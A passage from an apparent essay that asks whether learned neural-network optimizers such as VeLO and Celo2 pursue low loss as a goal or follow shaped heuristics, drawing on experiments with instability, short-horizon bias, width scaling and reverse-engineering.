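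Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, prove a related result for optimizers that converge at a steady exponential rate, as gradient descent is guaranteed to do on some classes of problem. If a learned optimizer converges at the same rate and its steps also shrink at that rate, it is equivalent to gradient descent plus learned changes that shrink exponentially. Conversely, adding any such changes to gradient descent preserves its rate, apart from a slower-growing factor. The guarantee limits the size of the learned changes and holds whether they come from a heuristic or from something that pursues low loss.

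The nominal term also makes the rule in the example persistent in the philosophers' sense, but only in the way that the marble is.

### Short-horizon bias

A learned optimizer can also do badly on long runs without becoming unstable. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) shows that tuning an update rule on short runs favors step sizes that are too small for long runs.

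Suppose a bowl has a steep direction with curvature 1 and a shallow one with curvature 0.01. Its minimum moves randomly in the steep direction, with variance 1, and stays still in the shallow one. SGD starts at the average minimum in the steep direction but 10 units from the minimum in the shallow one. With a step size of 1, each step jumps to the latest random minimum in the steep direction, which keeps the loss high, but covers 1% of the remaining distance in the shallow direction. With a step size of 0.1, SGD averages out most of the noise but covers only 0.1% of the remaining distance each step. The table omits the loss that no optimizer could avoid.

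| Step size | Loss after 20 steps | Loss after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 1 for 480 steps, then 0.1 for 20 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Tuning on 20-step runs would select the smaller step size, even though its loss after 500 steps is about seven times that of the schedule that starts with large steps.

Wu and colleagues found the same effect on a noisy, bowl-shaped loss with 1,000 parameters. They compared two schedules for SGD with momentum (a running average of past steps). The schedule that always minimized the expected loss at the next step ended with a loss of 63.86, while the one tuned for low loss at step 250 reached 4.25. This short-horizon bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. When they removed the noise, the two schedules matched. The earlier example has no noise and equal curvature in both directions, so it contains no short-horizon bias.

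They also tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that classified handwritten digits, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned over 100 steps gave a training loss more than a thousand times higher than the schedule tuned over all 20,000.

### Which failure fits a near-term goal?

We would expect short-horizon bias from a system that competently pursued low loss at a nearby deadline. If the run ends at step 20, small steps are a better choice than larger ones.

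Instability doesn't fit this description. In the two-parameter example, a second multiplier of 0.999 would have given a lower loss than 1.001 at every step. The uphill steps are therefore a mistake for any goal of low loss, whatever its deadline. Either a heuristic shaped by training or the methods of a goal pursuer with limited ability could contain such a mistake.

A rising loss is a mistake, however, only if preventing the rise would have lowered the loss at the deadline. When Wu and colleagues tuned the schedule for step 250, they had to cap the learning rate because the tuned schedule otherwise let the loss become very large before bringing it down again.

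The term "short-horizon bias" can blur this distinction. Kristiansen and colleagues use it for any bias from a fixed meta-training horizon that stops an optimizer from working on longer runs, which seems to include instability.

Two early learned optimizers were meta-trained on 100-step runs with the same small digit classifier, but they failed differently on longer runs. According to *Learning Gradient Descent*, the 2016 optimizer by Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the classifier well for 200 steps, but the loss rose dramatically on much longer runs. The paper's own optimizer, RNNprop, was still lowering the loss after 10,000 steps, though it did slightly worse than some hand-designed optimizers. The rising loss looks like instability. RNNprop's result looks more like short-horizon bias, although slow progress can have other causes.

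VeLO's slow divergence after the announced end of a run is harder to classify. If the parameters were already growing along some directions before the announced end, VeLO was making a mistake even by the standard of low loss at that step. If that growth began only afterwards, the divergence would be consistent both with a goal of low loss at the announced end and with a clock input outside the range seen in training. Researchers could check by saving the parameters throughout a run, finding the directions that grew most after the announced end, and measuring growth along them before it.

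### What finite runs leave open

Meta-training scores a learned optimizer only on the steps within its training runs. Two update rules that behave identically for 2,000 steps get the same meta-loss on 2,000-step runs, even if one of them later diverges. *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize* (Sucker and Ochs, 2024) makes a similar point about proving convergence. Convergence is a "tail event", meaning that it doesn't depend on any finite number of steps, so nobody can observe it directly.

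Finite runs can still provide evidence about convergence. Sucker and Ochs identify properties that together imply convergence and that researchers can check during training. They use the results on sample problems to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the optimizer will converge on new problems. The bound holds only if the new problems come from the same distribution as the samples, so it offers little help with distribution shift.

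Meta-training does not select for behavior beyond the training horizon. At step 10,000, for example, it would not have removed a heuristic optimizer's errors or improved a goal-pursuing optimizer's skill. The theory therefore explains why learned optimizers often fail on long runs, but it does not help determine whether they follow heuristics or pursue a goal.

The noisy quadratic model also leaves out the behavior that could best distinguish the two, which is changing course when the loss rises. Because A is constant, the rule in the example responds to the second gradient in the same proportion whether that gradient is 0.01 or 219. It can't change course, so we can't tell from the eigenvalues whether a real optimizer that receives the loss would.

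### How far the model applies to real networks

Harrison and colleagues say it is unclear how closely neural network training resembles the bowl-shaped problems used in their analysis. The model also assumes a fixed matrix, A, but many learned optimizers track how long training has run, so their equivalent of A can change during a run. If an optimizer has a memory, the parameters and the memory have to be stable together.

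Quadratic models can still describe some aspects of training very well. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted such a model to small language-model runs, then predicted the test losses of runs that used up to about 1,000 times as much computation. Its predictions were more accurate than those of the widely used loss formula from the Chinchilla study. In early experiments, though, changing the initial learning rate affected its predictions more than it affected real language models. This is a serious limitation here because stability depends heavily on step size.

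*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that quadratic models exaggerate instability. The researchers examined over 3,000 saved points from more than 100 language-model training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters, and approximated the loss around each point with a quadratic function. In some directions the approximation curved slightly downward, like the top of a ridge, which Theorem 1 assumes never happens. Gradient descent on such a function moves away from the ridge at any step size, so the approximation predicts divergence, yet the real training remained stable. Even after the researchers compensated for the downward curvature, a slightly higher learning rate would make gradient descent on the approximation overshoot and diverge at many of the saved points.

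An eigenvalue slightly above 1 therefore doesn't show that a real run will fail. In the two-parameter example, the loss reaches 24,000 only because the sides of the bowl rise forever, whereas a real network's loss may level off or change shape as the parameters move. A run can also fail without such an eigenvalue, since VeLO's growing weights did damage through numerical precision, which the noisy quadratic model doesn't include. To find out whether a particular breakdown began with a small instability, researchers could save a run before the loss rises, identify the directions in which the learned optimizer is moving steadily uphill, and rerun it without those movements.

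## Experiments that repair the failures

Engineers have repaired many of these failures, and a repair can serve as an experiment on the cause. If changing one thing removes a failure, that thing probably contributed to it. Some repairs leave the trained optimizer unchanged and alter only its circumstances or how its outputs are used. If the optimizer then does well, it already had most of the ability it needed. Other repairs involve meta-training a new optimizer, which may differ from the old one in more ways than the engineers intended.

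### Early repairs

In an early repair, Wichrowska and colleagues randomized the initial step size during meta-training to keep their optimizer from memorizing a schedule. The optimizer did not receive the step size, so it had to use the gradients to set whether its steps should be larger or smaller. The team also varied the length of the runs, with a few lasting much longer than the rest. On a randomly generated quadratic bowl, the initial step size then affected the learned optimizer much less than it affected hand-designed ones.

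This is a small form of persistence, because the optimizer corrects a disturbance to its own step size. But meta-training included such disturbances in every run, so a reflex would do the same. The repair also had limits when the optimizer trained Inception V3, a large image classifier. The loss eventually rose again and leveled off at about 6.5, not far below the roughly 6.9 that guessing evenly among 1,000 categories would give.

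Metz and colleagues found two remedies for VeLO's trouble with long runs. One was to meta-train it on longer runs, which changed the update rule. The other kept the rule but applied it once for every ten gradients, so a run with 100,000 gradients had only 10,000 updates, a length similar to those in meta-training. The unchanged rule could evidently do better than it had on long runs, although using more data for each update may also have helped by reducing noise. Weight decay, the remedy for growing activations, also left VeLO's parameters unchanged.

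### A built-in descent step

Harrison and colleagues designed STAR to correct the instability that their stability theorem describes. They started from the 197-parameter optimizer and added six parameters. STAR's update has two parts:

update = built-in step + learned step

built-in step = 0.001 × exp(0.001 × m₁) × g

learned step = 0.001 × (d ÷ v) × exp(0.001 × m₂)

Here g is a descent step from a fixed formula, which combines Adam with averages of the gradient over several timescales. The network outputs d, m₁ and m₂. It can make g larger or smaller but can't reverse it. Dividing d by v, a running measure of gradient size, keeps the learned step in proportion. During meta-training, the team also applied strong weight decay to the network's own weights, which discourages large outputs even for unfamiliar inputs.

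After meta-training on 2,000-step runs, the original optimizer diverged on longer runs, while STAR still performed well after almost 100 times as many steps. STAR also worked on tasks very different from its meta-training task, which was training a small network to classify pictures of clothing. One of these tasks was training a transformer with 175 times as many parameters. The original optimizer diverged on all four such tasks that Harrison and colleagues highlight, while STAR kept lowering the loss, provided the researchers chose a suitable amount of weight decay.

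None of the changes gave STAR information about the loss. The main change added a hand-designed formula for going downhill. Its success suggests that the old rule had been taking steps that were too large or went uphill. Either a heuristic or an optimizer that pursued low loss unskillfully could do that. Because some of STAR's robustness comes from the formula, that robustness is weak evidence about the learned part.

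### Wider networks

The width of a network is the number of units in each hidden layer. In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) studied width in an unusually well-controlled comparison. They meta-trained a standard and a modified version of each of two designs, VeLO's and the 197-parameter one. All four optimizers were meta-trained on the same tasks, and the two versions of each design had the same computing budget. The tasks were to train simple networks 128, 512 or 1,024 units wide to classify small photographs, in runs of 1,000 steps. The team then used the optimizers to train networks up to 8,192 units wide for 5,000 steps.

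Width matters because each unit in a hidden layer adds up contributions from all the units in the layer before it, a number called the fan-in. Suppose that every input to a unit is 1 and the optimizer raises every incoming weight by 0.001. The unit's total rises by 0.128 if the fan-in is 128, and by 64 times as much, 8.192, if the fan-in is 8,192. Real updates are less uniform, but Thérien and colleagues assume that training aligns weights and inputs enough for the total to grow in a similar way.

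The 197-parameter rule has no good way of detecting the problem, because its rescaled inputs don't directly show how wide the network is.

The modified versions use the maximal-update parametrization, or µP, which people had previously used to tune Adam on a narrow network and reuse the same settings on a wide one. It makes three changes:

- It divides every update to a hidden layer by the fan-in. In the example, the unit's total then rises by 0.001 at either width.
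- It sets the variance of the initial weights to 1 divided by the fan-in, except in the output layer, where the variance is 1.
- It divides the output layer's totals by the fan-in.

Only the first change affects the optimizer's steps, while the other two alter the optimizee.

On wider versions of the meta-training task, the standard 197-parameter optimizer diverged above a width of 2,048, while the modified optimizers reached lower losses as the networks got wider. The team then compared six optimizers on the widest networks for five tasks, including training a vision transformer and a language model. The standard learned optimizers diverged within 1,000 steps on four tasks and did not lower the loss on the fifth.

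| Optimizer | Average rank on the widest networks after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 197-parameter design with µP | 1.6 |
| VeLO design with µP | 2.0 |
| Adam with µP | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 3.8 |
| 197-parameter design, standard | 5.2 |
| VeLO design, standard | 5.8 |

The comparison is a little unfair to AdamW, because Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations of its settings on each task, but only at a width of 1,024. The comparison between the learned optimizers is fairer, because the standard versions were meta-trained on the same three widths. Variety in meta-training was therefore not enough to prevent the failure.

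Adam has the same problem without µP. In the wider networks, the hidden-layer pre-activations blew up immediately under standard Adam and noticeably later under the standard learned optimizers. Lacking the right goal is not a plausible explanation for Adam's failure.

The repair also helped in ways that the theory behind µP doesn't cover. The standard 197-parameter optimizer diverged immediately on a simple network with 16 layers instead of 3, while the modified one remained stable. The optimizers were also tested for 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training horizon, on three networks of a familiar width, 1,024 units. The modified optimizers steadily lowered the loss on all three. The better of the standard ones made no progress on one network, became unstable on another and diverged after 8,000 steps on the third. Thérien and colleagues suspect that µP helps here because it keeps the hidden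 layers' totals stable.

If they are right, failures on wide networks, deep networks and long runs partly share a cause, so these failures are weaker evidence for a shaped heuristic than three independent failures would be.

The VeLO design is the better test of goal pursuit because, unlike the 197-parameter one, it receives the loss and can set a separate step size for each layer. µP implies that hidden-layer steps should differ about eightfold across the three meta-training widths and shrink another eightfold from 1,024 to 8,192 units. The standard VeLO-style optimizer could have taken smaller steps as the loss rose, but it didn't do this well enough to prevent divergence. This is some evidence that it follows a heuristic rather than pursuing a goal. The same result would be stronger evidence for the original VeLO, because this optimizer was meta-trained only on simple image classifiers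 and may just have lacked the ability.

### Celo2

Celo2 repairs a failure by having the optimizer learn less. In *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-trained the two parts of its predecessor, Celo, one after the other. One was a small network that produced an update for each parameter. The other was an LSTM that received the loss and the fraction of training completed, and set the overall step size. Celo beat VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on a varied set of tasks, but it didn't generalize to large-scale ones. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this to learning the step-size schedule as well as the update rule. In Celo2, they dropped the LSTM and left the schedule to the user.

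At each step, Celo2 does the following:

1. It updates its running averages of the gradients and squared gradients, then rescales all its input features.
2. A network with two layers of eight units outputs a single number, d, for each weight. There is no separate output for magnitude.
3. It orthogonalizes each matrix of these numbers, a technique from Muon that makes the update about equally strong in every direction in which the matrix acts.
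4. It divides the numbers by their root mean square, so that their mean square is 1.
5. It multiplies them by the user's step size and subtracts the result from the weights, along with any weight decay.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose a matrix has four weights and the numbers for them are 0.3, −0.4, 0 and 0. Their root mean square is 0.25, and dividing by it gives 1.2, −1.6, 0 and 0. Numbers 100 times as large would give the same result, so the user controls the overall size of the step, however badly scaled the network's outputs are.

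Meta-training Celo2 on the tiny image tasks took 4.5 GPU-hours, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Celo2 then trained language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters without becoming unstable. In these language experiments, the step size rose during the first 5% of the run and then gradually fell to zero, and Adam updated the word embeddings. Celo2 also trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. The task was well within VeLO's range, since VeLO's meta-training had included longer runs, vision transformers and photographs from the same collection.

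The best step size for Celo2 was 0.000464 on the smallest language model and 0.00002 on the largest, about 23 times smaller. The researchers found these values by trying seven step sizes, so Celo2 did not have to infer from the training statistics that the larger model needed smaller steps.

Moudgil and colleagues also tested which ingredients matter, using a simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalization. They tuned the step size for each variant on the 30-million-parameter language model.

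| Variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Full recipe for the simpler version | 3.812 |
| With a separate magnitude output for each weight | 3.900 |
| Without output normalization | 3.961 |
| With output normalization in use but not in meta-training | 3.992 |
| Without task augmentation in meta-training | 4.417 |

Task augmentation made the biggest difference. Each meta-training run uses a random number τ, dividing the optimizee's initial parameters by τ and multiplying the parameters by τ whenever the optimizee uses them. The optimizee starts out computing the same function, but if τ is 100, its gradients are 100 times as large, and changing a stored parameter by 0.001 changes the value the optimizee uses by 0.1. A rule that works at only one numerical scale will do badly in meta-training. VeLO's meta-training also included some tasks with rescaled weights, so augmentation alone doesn't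 explain why Celo2 holds up better.

Normalizing the optimizer's outputs only after meta-training did not help, presumably because tuning the step size had already corrected any constant error of scale. Normalizing them during meta-training as well did help, because it led to a different update rule. However, adding orthogonalization only after meta-training improved the loss on the 124-million-parameter model, so part of Celo2's recipe also works on an unchanged rule.

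### Changing how the rule is trained

Huang and colleagues kept the designs of two optimizers and changed only their meta-training. Their method, ELO ("efficient long-horizon learning"), addresses the optimizers' lack of exposure to the later stages of training. After each run, it saves the state with the lowest loss, typically the point where progress stopped or the loss began to diverge. The next run starts from the saved state with probability 0.8 and from random parameters otherwise.

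On their own, these restarts made meta-training unstable and produced a poor optimizer, because they exposed it to difficult situations before it could make reliable updates. ELO therefore begins by having the optimizer imitate an expert, which is AdamW for the small per-parameter design and Muon for Celo2:

meta-loss = (1 − α) × imitation error + α × task loss

During meta-training, α rises from 0 to 1, so the optimizer ends up training on the task loss alone. The imitation error measures how much the optimizer's update differs from the expert's in direction and length. The best weights were 0.7 for direction and 0.3 for length. Imitation without restarts stabilized meta-training and greatly improved the optimizer. Adding the restarts improved it further, especially late in training.

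With ordinary meta-training, the small optimizer trained a vision transformer to 32.1% accuracy on ImageNet. With ELO, it reached 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. ELO also raised the accuracy for Celo2, which had much less room to improve, from 75.9% to 76.4%.

The two versions of the small optimizer had the same design and inputs, so missing information can't explain most of the first version's failure. This counts against one defense of limited pursuit. Lack of skill could still explain the failure, but the second version gained much of its skill by copying AdamW, a formula that doesn't represent the loss.

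The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* is robust for a different reason. It stores averages of past gradients from separate periods, and each update is a weighted combination of them. It can vary the weights on recent and older gradients, but it can't move in a direction unrelated to them. Its meta-training took less than one GPU-hour and used 160-step runs on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each.

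It then trained most of BERT-Tiny, a small language model, for 100,000 steps. The final validation loss was 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. However, Adam used its default settings, and it also updated the embeddings and the output layer in both runs. The learned optimizer's memory could cover the whole run, whereas in meta-training it had covered only 63 steps. When the researchers limited the memory to 63 steps again, training still converged, but the loss was 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's.

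### Did the repairs correct a faulty mapping?

µP and Celo2's normalization cured failures without giving the optimizer a representation of the loss, a forecast of it or a way to compare possible updates. They only changed how training statistics translate into steps. This suggests that the original problem was a faulty mapping from gradients to steps, which is what we would expect of a heuristic outside the conditions that shaped it. It also counts against competent pursuit of some other goal, which dividing the updates by the fan-in would hardly have changed to low loss.

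One objection is that an optimizer could have been aiming at low loss all along, but with badly calibrated steps. Similarly, someone who can't read a road sign may still be trying to find the way home. Glasses help by correcting the image on the retina. They contain no representation of home and don't give the person the goal of getting there. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the person was following a mere heuristic before.

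This objection shows that recovery after rescaling does not rule out limited pursuit. But we have other evidence that the person has a goal. Without glasses, they might walk up to the sign or ask for directions. The equivalent for a learned optimizer would be trying smaller steps when the loss rose. The 197-parameter rule doesn't receive the loss, so its failure to do this is weak evidence against goal pursuit. The standard VeLO-style optimizer does receive the loss but still diverged on the wide networks.

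Glasses also leave the person otherwise unchanged, while most of these repairs produced a new optimizer. Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) applied µP's scaling during meta-training as well as in use, as they explain in *Train Small, Generalize Large*, an earlier version of their paper. That is more like comparing two people, only one of whom grew up with glasses. VeLO's remedies fit the analogy better, because updating once every ten gradients and adding weight decay both helped the same trained rule. They show that VeLO had an ability it wasn't using, but a heuristic can also have unused abilities.

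A more direct test would be to take the standard VeLO-style optimizer, which diverges at a width of 8,192, and divide its hidden-layer steps by eight without retraining it. If the loss then fell normally, the divergence would have been due entirely to miscalibrated step sizes.

Researchers could then test whether the optimizer can compensate for bad calibration on its own. On a network of a width used in meta-training, they could multiply its steps by a factor that slowly rises from 1 to 8, without giving it the factor as an input, and record the steps it outputs before the multiplication. If those steps shrank enough to keep the loss falling, the optimizer would be correcting a disturbance that its meta-training had not included. This would be better evidence of goal pursuit than the similar behavior of Wichrowska and colleagues' optimizer, which was meta-trained with random step sizes.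 If the steps stayed the same while the loss exploded, it would be hard to attribute the failure to missing information, because the optimizer's inputs would reflect the problem and it could respond by shrinking its steps.

### Generalization without a goal

An optimizer can work in many new conditions without aiming at low loss. Adam and Muon are fixed formulas, and people use them on models of very different kinds and sizes.

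An experiment by Moudgil and colleagues suggests that little of Celo2's success depends on anything like a goal. They compared Muon with a version of Celo2 on the 124-million-parameter language model. Apart from the tuned step size, the only difference was that Muon orthogonalizes an average of past gradients, while Celo2 orthogonalizes the output of its learned network. The final validation losses were 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3559 for Celo2. If Celo2's performance on this unfamiliar task were strong evidence of a goal, Muon's would be too.

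Celo2 also has fewer ways to pursue low loss than VeLO. It doesn't receive the loss, and normalization gives every update to a matrix the same overall size before the user's step size multiplies it. If the user chooses a step size ten times too large and the loss starts to climb, Celo2 can change the direction of its steps but can't make them smaller. It therefore can't preserve a low loss by nearly stopping, which is the simplest thing a goal-directed optimizer could do. Yet it outperformed VeLO on the largest language model and on the Atari games.

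Some of the goal pursuit in these experiments came from the researchers, who tried several step sizes for Celo2 and kept the one that worked best. This is a clear case of trying other means when one fails. VeLO had no such help, so a fair comparison would also count Celo2's discarded runs.

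## What the update rule computes inside

Stress tests and repairs give only indirect evidence of what a learned optimizer aims at, if it aims at anything. Because the optimizer is a small network with fixed parameters, researchers can also examine its computations directly. Two optimizers that behave alike might compute their updates differently, with one predicting how several possible updates would affect the loss and the other applying a fixed formula to the gradients.

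### Four optimizers taken apart

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues published the most detailed study of this kind, *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020). They meta-trained a separate optimizer on each of four tasks: linear regression, a standard test function with a curved valley, a small network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, and a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. On every task, the learned optimizer reached a lower average loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though the team had tuned each of those three by sampling 2,500 random settings.

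Each learned optimizer was a recurrent network that ran separately on every parameter and received only that parameter's gradient. It kept a memory, a list of numbers that changed at every step. The researchers froze this memory at various moments and plotted the update that the optimizer would make for each possible gradient. For SGD, this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate, so the slope of a learned optimizer's plot gives its effective learning rate. They also held the gradient constant and looked for fixed points, where the memory stops changing. Near a fixed point, a linear approximation describes the memory well. Along each of its main directions, the memory v follows

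new v = β × v + α × g + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum, and β is an eigenvalue of the approximation. In one optimizer for linear regression, running a single direction alone reproduced the whole optimizer almost exactly, and that direction's α and β matched the best settings for ordinary momentum. After more meta-training, the optimizer outperformed momentum.

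The optimizers also limited the effect of large gradients, as engineers do by hand when they "clip" gradients. The update grew with the gradient up to a point and then leveled off. On the digits task, very large gradients even produced smaller updates than moderately large ones, and the researchers could not find a reason for this. A run of large gradients also moved the memory to a region where the effective learning rate was lower. RMSProp has a similar effect by a different mechanism.

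Two of the four optimizers, those for linear regression and digits, had a built-in learning-rate schedule, although they received no clock as input. Even with the gradient held at zero, their memory drifted from its starting values toward a fixed point, and this drift first raised the effective learning rate and then lowered it. Because the drift doesn't depend on how training is going, this part of their behavior fits a shaped heuristic better than goal pursuit.

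The mechanisms were broadly similar across tasks, but meta-training had fitted their details to each one. This may explain some of the failures on unfamiliar models. An update that levels off at a gradient size suited to one kind of network may level off far too early or too late for another. An optimizer that pursued low loss could still have badly fitted parts like these, but nothing in the study required the researchers to assume that the optimizers they examined pursued low loss.

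Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand how the mechanisms fit together. Their optimizers were also unlikely to contain anything more sophisticated, since each copy received only one number per step. VeLO's LSTM receives much more input, and Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering it as an open problem.

### Distilling an optimizer into a formula

Another approach is to look for a short formula that does the same job as the network. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, ran learned optimizers on training tasks and recorded their inputs and outputs. A search program then generated formulas, altered them at random and kept those that best matched the recorded outputs, with a preference for simple ones. From the 2016 LSTM design by Andrychowicz and colleagues, they obtained

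change = 0.013 × exp(−0.835 × asinh(t)) × (erfc(sinh(g) + S) − 1)

Here t is the step number, g is the current gradient, and S is a weighted sum of the last 20 gradients after tanh has limited their size. S acts as momentum. The part with t is a schedule that shrinks about tenfold between steps 1 and 20. The function erfc gives values between 0 and 2, so the last bracket stays between −1 and 1, which caps the size of the step. The LSTM received only gradients, so t presumably stands for something tracked in its memory, like the drift that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found.

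Neither the loss nor a forecast of it appears in the formula. If such formulas can replace the networks, little of the networks' behavior needs a hidden search to explain it. Zheng and colleagues tested this by using the original optimizers and their formulas to train a slightly deeper network than the one used for distillation. With RNNprop, the 2017 optimizer that kept improving on long runs, the loss was 0.12 for the original optimizer and 0.14 for its formula. With an improved version of the 2016 design, the loss was 0.19 for the original and 0.33 for the formula, though both of these results varied widely.

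A weighted sum of recent gradient features, distilled from a small variant of RNNprop, accounted for 88% of the variation in that variant's updates. After further tuning, the formula trained an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters to 95.40% accuracy, compared with 95.31% for the best of 12 settings of SGD.

The remaining 12% could matter, especially under unfamiliar conditions, where the formula's updates may differ from the network's. The method also reveals less about the network's internal computation than it seems to, because it matches only inputs and outputs. For example, an optimizer that searched for the best step size on bowls that all had curvature c would choose 1/c every time. The formula "divide the gradient by c" would reproduce its updates perfectly without containing any search.

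Later work has extended the method without settling this. Goldie and colleagues used it in 2025 on learned algorithms for reinforcement learning. The formulas that matched the originals most closely gave better results than those chosen to balance accuracy and simplicity, so the simpler ones seem to have lost something useful. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) skips the neural network and searches directly for short formulas built from the ingredients of mainstream optimizers. The formula is then the whole mechanism, with no hidden workings. *SymTorch* (2026) presents a general tool for distilling neural networks and still describes the approach as underexplored.

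### Which optimizers receive the loss

An optimizer can respond to the loss directly only if the loss is one of its inputs. The designs in the table all receive gradients or statistics computed from them. The last row describes a network from *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* (2021) that adjusts the settings of a hand-designed optimizer during training.

| Optimizer | Loss input | Clock input |
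|---|---|---|
| 2016 LSTM design | None | None |
| RNNprop | None | None |
| The four optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied | None | None |
| 197-parameter design | None | Number of steps so far |
| OPEN | None | Progress through the run and through the current batch |
| Celo2 | None | None |
| L3RS | Yes | Yes |
| VeLO | Whether the training loss is rising or falling | Fraction of the run completed |
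| Settings controller (2021) | Training and validation loss | Fraction of the run completed |

Most of these optimizers get information about the loss only from its gradients. According to Zheng and colleagues, an optimizer that Chen and colleagues built in 2017 instead takes the history of the loss as its input, so its updates must depend on the loss if they respond to the problem at all.

When an optimizer has other inputs as well, access to the loss doesn't show that the loss guides its updates. Suppose an optimizer sets its step size by the rule

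step size = 0.01 × exp(−a × L − b × C)

L is −1 when the loss is falling and +1 when it is rising, and C is a clock that goes from −1 to +1 during the run. If meta-training sets a, the weight on L, to 0, the optimizer receives the loss but doesn't use it. With a = 0.1 and a weight of b = 2 on C, a change from falling to rising loss cuts the steps by 18%, while the clock cuts them by 98% over the run. Meta-training may do little to separate the two influences, because in an ordinary run the loss falls quickly at first and then flattens as the clock advances, so either input can produce smaller steps at the right time.

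VeLO uses its loss input to some extent, since it took smaller steps when Metz and colleagues fed it a rising validation loss. But an optimizer that receives the loss can also behave in ways the loss doesn't explain. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) gave a predecessor of VeLO both the training and validation loss, and meta-trained it for low validation loss. They then tested it on the function ½(x − y)², which is zero wherever x equals y. Starting from (3, 1), Adam goes to the nearest solution, (2, 2). The learned optimizer also moved toward the line of solutions, but it drifted along the line to (0, 0).

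The gradient is zero all along the line from (2, 2) to (0, 0), so moving along it doesn't lower the loss. The optimizer probably drifts this way because smaller weights often improve validation loss in real networks. Here the drift looks more like a habit that continues where it has no use, although one could call it a sensible policy for an optimizer that aims at low validation loss.

Removing the loss input would be a more direct test, but no one appears to have published an experiment that does this to a learned update rule. Researchers have removed other inputs. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer without the step number did nearly as well as the full version, while one without momentum features failed to converge. Wichrowska and colleagues removed several features and repeated meta-training each time, but the loss is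 not among the features they name.

The closest experiment is in *AutoLoss* (2018), where a learned controller decides the order of training operations but Adam computes the weight changes. On a regression task, the error was 0.070 with all the controller's inputs and 0.101 without the recent loss values. Removing any other input listed did less damage. A learned controller can therefore make good use of the loss, but choosing what to train next is a different task from computing an update.

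Researchers would need to run two versions of the experiment on VeLO. Repeating meta-training without the loss input would show whether the loss is useful. Replacing that input with a constant in the finished optimizer would show whether VeLO's learned rule depends on it, although the constant might be unlike the inputs the optimizer received in meta-training.

### Does the update rule search?

Even a learned optimizer that depends heavily on the loss might not be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective the system itself explicitly represents.

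A line search, a standard technique in hand-designed optimization, is an example of what this could mean for an update rule. It tries several step sizes, calculates the loss after each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In the steep bowl where SGD diverged, the loss is ½ × 25 × φ², which is 12.5 at φ = 1. From there, step sizes of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 would give losses of about 28, 0.8 and 7, so a line search would choose 0.05.

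Each learned update rule described here takes in statistics and outputs one update, with no built-in procedure for comparing candidate updates by their predicted effect. VeLO blends a bank of small networks without testing what each would do to the loss. Meta-training does compare candidate optimizers, but that search ends before anyone uses the finished optimizer.

Training as a whole is a search through the optimizee's possible parameters, whether a learned optimizer or SGD does the training. The loss function for this search is written into the surrounding program, so the search is not evidence either way about whether the update rule has an objective of its own.

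A network might still develop a search that nobody designed, but this is very hard to believe of the 197-parameter rule. Metz and colleagues point out that such a tiny network amounts to a handful of arithmetic operations once its matrix multiplications are written out, much like a hand-designed optimizer. VeLO's LSTM is far larger, so it might be able to crudely forecast how different step sizes would affect the loss. Nobody has shown that it does, and its known responses to the clock and the loss don't require such a forecast.

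### Control without search

In *Selection vs Control*, an Alignment Forum essay, Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two different things. Selection means evaluating many options and picking a good one, as a line search does. Control means steering a single course as it unfolds, as a heat-seeking missile does. Demski gives examples instead of a precise definition. The essay also objects that defining optimizers by search rules out bottle caps but also rules out much more powerful systems.

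On this view, the absence of search doesn't rule out a goal. People sometimes say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, although it only measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off. A learned optimizer is similar during a run because it can't try an update and take it back, so its behavior is more naturally described as control than as search.

The adaptation that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found is a feedback loop in which large gradients lower the effective learning rate. The loop controls the size of the optimizer's steps. This usually helps to lower the loss, but the loop doesn't measure the loss.

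VeLO is a better candidate because it can respond to a rising loss. But its inputs don't show how low the loss is, so it has no target value like the thermostat's 20 degrees. At most, those inputs would directly support a controller that keeps the loss from rising.

Researchers could look for such a controller by applying the freezing method to VeLO. They would save its memory mid-run, vary only the loss inputs for a few steps, and plot the resulting step sizes. They would then repeat this with the clock at different readings, including some beyond the announced end. If a rising loss reduced the steps at every reading, VeLO would contain something like a thermostat for the loss. If the response disappeared once the clock passed 100%, the supposed controller would work only in the conditions VeLO was trained under, which would help explain why the loss slowly diverges when people continue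 a finished run.

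## How hand-designed optimizers, trained agents and animals fail

Nobody has yet checked whether VeLO contains anything that regulates the loss the way a thermostat regulates temperature. But we can test the argument from failure on systems that people understand better. People wrote the formulas for SGD and Adam, so we know how they work. Researchers have trained agents on known rewards and then changed the agents' surroundings. And most people would agree that at least some animals have goals. If systems with and without goals fail in the same ways, we can't tell from a failure which kind of system a learned optimizer is.

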